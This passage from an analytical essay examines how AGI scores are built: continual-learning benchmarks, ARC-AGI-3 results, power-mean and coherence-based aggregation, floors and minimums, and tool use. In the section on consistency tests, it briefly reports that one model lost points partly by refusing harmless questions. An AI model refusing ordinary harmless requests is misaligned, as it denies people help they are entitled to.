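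Keeping everything worked at least about as well as using the specialised memory systems. Notes sometimes did harm because systems drew false general lessons from a few cases or held on to outdated beliefs. When GPT-5.4 kept its whole conversation, almost all of its gain came from adapting within a stable situation, and it carried little over when the situation changed. Stored experience helped, but the systems missed most of the possible improvement. The formula uses the maximum score rather than a human one, so the results don't show how far the systems fall short of people.

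*Continual Learning Exam* tests newer models on 120 professional tasks, each with five linked assignments. In one task, an engineer lists bug fixes for a processor design, then uses the list to diagnose a fault, patch the design, check its security and write a notice for customers. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, completed 47.7% of the assignments when it could revise each once after feedback, and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks.

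These numbers may understate how well the system learns. A system that fails one assignment automatically fails the later ones in that task. After passing an assignment, Opus 5 passed the next one 66% to 85% of the time, with no steady decline. To pass an assignment, the system must meet all of its roughly 27 criteria. If it met each criterion 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass 44% of the assignments it attempted.

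The grading could also be at fault. An AI grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual criteria, but if its errors were independent, it would agree with them on all 27 criteria in only about 42% of assignments. The researchers also didn't compare agents with and without their memories, so the results don't separate learning from general skill.

The software that manages a model's tools and notes also makes a large difference. With the same six models, the agent program Hermes-Agent completed an average of 28.2% of the assignments, while another, OpenClaw, completed 16.8%. Some of what looks like a model's ability to learn therefore comes from the program around it.

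Periodic retraining can make up for a lack of learning in use. If the developer in the earlier example replaces the fixed system every six months with a version that scores 15 points higher, it averages 77.5% over the first year, compared with 70% for the learner. The learner leads only between months nine and twelve. But retraining is too slow for a lesson that someone needs tomorrow, and a developer may not have access to private information such as a company's internal rules. Notes are more useful in those cases.

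### Learning new environments

AI has made faster progress at learning within a single session, as results on the ARC-AGI-3 games show. ARC Prize measures how efficiently a player turns information from the game into a working strategy. In March, the leading AI systems scored below 1%, while Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game. In July, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, an agent called Tycho scored 100% on the public games, although its developers could study those games beforehand.

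GPT-6 Astra earned its near-perfect score on games that aren't public. In a run with OpenAI's own software at the highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public and include only players who completed the level, so they are a fairly demanding standard. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the comparison used to be with the second-best player on each level. The new scoring rules raised scores only slightly, so they don't explain the jump since March.

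This is strong evidence that a model can learn new rules at least as efficiently as people, if efficiency is measured by the number of actions. Chollet's formula also counts prior knowledge, and a model's training gives it far more of that than a person has. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations. Memory also mattered, since Astra did much worse when it had to rely on notes it had saved than when the software preserved its earlier reasoning.

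Researchers are also working on models that change their own parameters, or weights. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes work by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model with 27 billion parameters examined its graded answers to mathematics problems. It found an internal pattern that separated finished answers from those that ran out of space, and weakened that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 points. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may come to see the work as a turning point. The work shows that a model can make a lasting improvement to itself, but correcting a habit of leaving answers unfinished is different from remembering a person's name or learning a trade.

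### Counting learning twice

Giving extra weight to abilities that enable learning can count them twice, once directly and once through their results. If a 10-point gain in memory storage eventually raises general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics by 5 points each, and every domain has a weight of 10%, the total score rises by 2.5 points, with 1 point from storage and 1.5 from the other three. Storage already affects the total as much as a domain weighted at 25% would, and tripling its weight would increase that effect.

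This objection is stronger for people than for current AI. A person with good knowledge must have been able to learn, so a knowledge test partly measures learning. GPT-5 scored 90% on general knowledge despite scoring 0% on long-term memory storage, because its knowledge came from its developer's training. For systems like this, a separate learning score adds information that the other domains don't.

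A definition of what a system can do now also doesn't have to predict what it will be able to do later. A bright six-year-old may learn faster than most adults but doesn't yet have a well-educated adult's abilities. The opposite case is Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form lasting memories of facts and events after brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953. Two years later he scored 112 on an intelligence test, above the average of 100. He could still reason and had kept much of what he learned before the operation, but he needed other people's care for the rest of his life.

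Molaison's case counts against Reynolds's claim that a mind must be able to retain new things to be generally intelligent, but it supports the view that a mind that can't will struggle to live or work independently. It is therefore defensible for a score of present ability to give storage the same weight as other abilities. A score meant to predict how useful a system will be over a year should give learning more weight, and the best evidence would come from testing the system at the same job on its first day and months later.

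## Averages, minimums and uneven profiles

Giving memory storage a larger weight means a zero there lowers the total more, but as long as the total is an average, strengths elsewhere can still offset it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this with the example of a system that scores 90% but has amnesia. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components. That comparison fits their formula badly, because under their average one broken component would reduce the engine's power by only a tenth.

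The rule for combining domain scores is chosen separately from the weights, and it can matter more. Moderate changes to the weights could lower GPT-5's total to 43.5%, but a different rule can lower it to zero.

### The power mean

Most of the rules that people propose belong to one family, the power means. If s_1 to s_n are a system's domain scores, written as numbers from 0 to 1, then:

M_p = ((s_1^p + s_2^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

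The exponent p controls how much a strength can make up for a weakness. With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. With p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score.

Take two invented systems with the same average over two domains:

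| Rule | p | Scores of 90% and 30% | Scores of 60% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 52% | 60% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 45% | 60% |
| Minimum | −∞ | 30% | 60% |

The choice of mean doesn't affect the balanced system's score. For the uneven system, it determines how much a gain in one domain counts relative to a gain in the other. Under the arithmetic mean, an extra point counts the same in either domain. Under the geometric mean, an extra point in the weak domain counts three times as much as one in the strong domain, and under the harmonic mean it counts nine times as much. In general, the ratio is (0.9 / 0.3)^(1 − p), where p is the exponent. Lowering the exponent therefore works like shifting weight towards whichever domain a system is worst at.

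### Fourati's measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, which he calls "coherent sufficiency". He calculates the power mean of the domain scores for exponents from −1 to 1 and averages the results, which is the area under the curve divided by its width. He stops at −1 rather than continuing towards the minimum, which would hide progress because it stays the same until the weakest domain improves.

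Fourati used the first published scores, which put GPT-5 at 58%:

| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

With the later domain scores, which add up to 57%, GPT-5 gets about 23%.

GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, and any product that includes a zero is zero, so its geometric mean would ordinarily be zero rather than the 16% in the table. Fourati avoids this by replacing every score below one in a million (10⁻⁶) with one in a million. On the later scores, the nine other domains multiply to 0.0073, and the tenth root of that is 0.611. The tenth root of 10⁻⁶ is 0.251, and multiplying the two roots gives 15%. The result therefore depends heavily on the minimum score Fourati chose to keep the mean above zero.

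He writes that this floor is small enough not to affect the scores, but other small floors give very different answers for GPT-5:

| Floor | Geometric mean | Average from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 22% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 8% | 22% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 15% | 23% |
| 1% | 39% | 36% |

Averaging over exponents makes the measure much less sensitive to the choice between tiny floors, mostly because a zero score brings the result close to zero across the negative half of the range, whichever tiny floor Fourati uses. But a floor of 1% adds 13 points, and 1% is easier to defend than 10⁻⁶ because Fourati describes the floor as the lowest detectable ability, and no test of memory storage could detect an ability of one in a million. The smallest step within a domain of the AGI Score is 10%.

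The same arithmetic distorts measured progress. As an illustration of a future model, Fourati raises GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30% and leaves its other scores unchanged. On the later scores, this raises the ordinary average from 57% to 60% and his measure from 23% to about 54%. Of those 31 points, 13 come from raising memory storage from 0% to 1%, though a system that remembered one phone number in a hundred would hardly be more useful than one that remembered none.

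Some zeros in the AGI Score, such as GPT-5's for adaptation, only mean that a system missed a cut-off. When Fourati recalculates the reasoning domain as a weighted geometric mean of its five parts, this one missed cut-off lowers GPT-5's score from 70% to 19%. He concludes that even 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. But if the zero for adaptation were counted as 1%, the reasoning score would be 48%. Averages that penalize low scores this heavily need finely graded scores, which a test with cut-offs doesn't provide.

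### Whether other benchmarks support the lower score

Fourati's main evidence that 24% is more accurate than 58% is that it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. GPT-5 Pro solved about 18% of them and GPT-5 at its "High" setting about 10%. He adds that GPT-4's 7% is close to its score of roughly 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of hard language tasks.

This is weak support. ARC-AGI-2 tests reasoning, whereas GPT-5's low result on Fourati's measure comes mainly from its low score for memory storage, which the puzzles don't test. If GPT-5 had full marks for reasoning and the same scores elsewhere, its result on Fourati's measure would rise only from 23% to 24%. GPT-5.6 has since solved more than 90% of the puzzles, and a model could do that without remembering anything from one day to the next. Two close matches, each with a different benchmark, could easily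 be a coincidence.

His second test did not follow this pattern. He applied the same formula to 17 benchmarks from Google's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, covering areas such as science, coding, video and long documents. Gemini 3 Pro scored 67% on his measure but 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2.

Gemini 3 Pro's ordinary average over the 17 benchmarks is 72%, so the stricter measure lowers its score by only about 5 points. Its lowest score is 23.4%, and none of the benchmarks tests whether a model remembers anything in a new session. Fourati accepts that a total can't measure progress towards AGI if the tests leave out an essential ability. The gap between 24% for GPT-5 and 67% for Gemini 3 Pro therefore comes more from differences between the two lists of tests than from differences between the two models.

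The second test also shows a risk of applying a strict rule to ordinary benchmarks. GPT-5.1 averages 58% on the same 17 benchmarks, 14 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. Under the harmonic mean, the gap grows to 50 points (61% to 11%). Most of the difference comes from two benchmarks. On one of them, a set of very hard math contest problems, GPT-5.1 scored 1%, and most educated adults would presumably do no better. Penalizing the lowest score makes sense when 100% represents human level in every domain, but when some tests are far harder than others, it mainly penalizes a system for failing the hardest one.

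### How many abilities a task needs

Fourati also argues that human abilities depend on each other and that complex systems are often only as good as their weakest component. Some abilities do depend on each other, such as working memory and reasoning. But the positive correlations he cites don't show that losing one ability would disable the rest, and Henry Molaison's case suggests that it doesn't have to.

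The better question is how many abilities a typical task needs at once. Suppose a system has full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth, and each task needs k of the ten, chosen at random. The system fails whenever the missing ability is among them, so it can do this share of the tasks:

1 − k / 10

If every task needs one ability, the system can do 90% of them, the same as its ordinary average. If every task needs five, it can do 50%, and if every task needs all ten, it can do none, the same as its minimum score. Fourati's measure gives this system 38%, which is close to the share of tasks it could do if they usually needed about six abilities.

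The same model can be applied to GPT-5 if we treat each domain score as the chance of succeeding at that part of a task and assume the chances are independent. GPT-5 would then complete 57% of tasks that need one ability, 31% of tasks that need two and 17% of tasks that need three. Fourati's 23% lies between the last two figures, so it may be a reasonable summary of GPT-5. But the model gives similar numbers without a floor, and researchers could check the model's main assumption. For example, ADeLe's ratings of what each question requires could show how many abilities real tasks combine.

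### A minimum in every domain

Extending the 70% minimum considered for memory storage to all ten domains would be a simpler way to keep strengths from offsetting gaps. The rule is easy to explain and requires no exponent or floor.

But a pass mark is a poor measure of progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both fail any minimum above zero. Counting the domains that pass helps, because GPT-4 reaches 70% in one domain and GPT-5 in four. The count still excludes improvement below the pass mark, so a system that improved from 10% to 60% in six domains would appear to have made no progress. A system that deserves to pass can also fail because of a measurement error in a single domain.

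Burnell and colleagues prefer a profile of scores to a single total, but they read profiles in a way that resembles a minimum rule. In their terms, a system below the human median in even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and is likely to struggle in some real situations, however good it is at the other nine. Most people would have such a weakness too, since few are above the median in everything. Todd similarly argues that current AI isn't yet AGI because it is still worse than almost all humans at some cognitive tasks, despite being superhuman at others.

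A profile still needs averages, because each faculty covers many tasks and the results have to be combined into one score. Burnell and colleagues mention aggregating the results or fitting a statistical model that uses the difficulty of each question to estimate a system's ability. A system that produces excellent speech but cannot control a computer could get a middling score for generation, and the profile would not show the gap between those two abilities.

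A profile is still the most informative of these options, and it can often settle a comparison. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, so no set of weights and no power mean can put GPT-4 ahead. When one system is better at memory and the other at reasoning, the profile gives no ranking, and a reader who wants one has to decide which ability matters more. For a definition of AGI, a profile plus a stated minimum would fit Hendrycks and colleagues' engine comparison better than their average does.

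### Uneven performance on easy questions

Models newer than GPT-5 are uneven as well. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related questions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

From these answers, the researchers calculated several scores that differ mainly in how they combine attempts. The ordinary score is the average share of correct answers. On the second score, a group gets credit if at least one of 16 attempts (four at each question) is right, so the score works like a maximum. On the third, a group gets credit only if all 16 are right, like a minimum. The five best models got 96% to 98% on the ordinary score and 100% on the second, but averaged 85.8% on the third.

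If the 3% of wrong answers were scattered at random, a model would get all 16 attempts right in about 61% of groups (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions. In one group about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. That question accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three together accounted for 11. So a model can have an ability in general and still fail one version of an easy task almost every time.

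The strict score, which requires every attempt to be right, also separates models with similar averages. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the ordinary score and 29.4 points behind on the strict score, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way something points. An AI judge classified the errors, and a second judge from another company attributed 72% to visual perception. The next table gives the share of groups in which all 16 attempts were right.

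| Model | Mathematics and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Spatial and positional | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.3% | 37.8% | 31.0% | 26.1% |

The best model has a fairly even profile here, and profiles become more uneven further down the table. People showed the opposite pattern to the models, doing best on the visual questions (84%) and worst on mathematics and algorithms (76%), although they answered a larger set of questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses in models, using a separate test of 2,876 short visual questions that its makers checked were easy for people.

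The 85.8% doesn't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The test also lacks a human figure for consistency. Four people each answered the first question of every group once and got 90.8% right, which is below the best models' ordinary score. People would also make mistakes if they had to answer four versions four times each. The test is good evidence that vision remains a weak point for models, but it doesn't show that people are more reliable overall. It also leaves out hearing, speed and memory between sessions, so it covers only part of the profile that an AGI score needs.

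### Strengths that cover for weaknesses inside a system

Compensation also happens before anyone adds up the scores. A language model that can't store memories can reread a long record of its work, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. In their view, search hides both the model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training and its lack of a private store of experience that it can keep up to date. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience.

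They therefore switch tools off for several tests, including those for memory storage and hallucinations. One critic asks why they don't also switch off chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Chain of thought also uses a strength, writing, to compensate for a weakness in logic, and GPT-5's "Auto" mode allowed it. The critic adds that workarounds can't be defined as whatever is expensive or inefficient, because training a language model is both. The deeper objection is that the tests assume a mind is a single unit. A system made of several limited parts might think as well as a person when the parts work together, but fail once a grader disconnects some of them.

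Kelly and colleagues let models think before answering, and then reduced the amount of thinking. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of groups with every attempt right fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and algorithms, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision. The choice of how much thinking to allow therefore reversed the model's profile, from stronger in mathematics and algorithms to stronger in vision.

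Human tests treat thinking and searching differently, which is a fair reason to do the same when scoring AI. A person taking an intelligence test may reason silently but may not look up the answer. Kelly and colleagues gave people pen and paper but banned calculators and web search, so a model that writes out its reasoning has roughly the same help. This supports the distinction in a score that compares AI with an unaided person, but it doesn't show that a system with built-in search lacks anything in practice.

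Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They argue that developers often don't disclose how a product works, that its components may be impossible to separate, and that the bare model would behave differently from the product people use. The human brain also has specialised parts. But they acknowledge that a model would seem to become more intelligent when someone wrote better software around it, much as a person would with a calculator. And a system that looks up a historical date online shows only that it can search, so they think each test needs its own decision about tools.

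The AGI Score treats tools less consistently than its warning about contortions suggests. It allows search for questions on current affairs but bans it in tests for hallucinations. It also awards points for generating images and for a natural voice, which may come from separate models within a product. The table shows which of GPT-5's points depend on these decisions.

| Part of the score | Current rule | GPT-5's points | Possible change under another rule |
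|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | Tools off | 0/10 | Up to +10 with saved notes, images and sound |
| Avoiding hallucinations | Tools off | 0/4 | Up to +4 with search |
| Commonsense, arithmetic, working memory for text | Tools off | 6/6 | None |
| Culture, including current affairs | Search on for current affairs | 1/2 | Up to −1 without search |
| Generating images and video, synthetic voice | Counted as the system's own | 4/6 | Up to −4 if only the language model counts |

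GPT-5's total could therefore be anywhere from 52% to 71%. The full 10 points for storage would be hard to get with written notes alone, because some of the tests involve faces, voices, films and diagrams. About 6 of those points are for things that are easy to write down, such as a user's preferences, a procedure, a story or a list.

Whether tool use counts matters far more under a strict combining rule. If GPT-5 got those 6 points by using notes and the 4 points for hallucinations by using search, its average would rise from 57% to 67%. Its score on Fourati's measure would rise from 23% to 62%, because its profile would no longer contain a zero.
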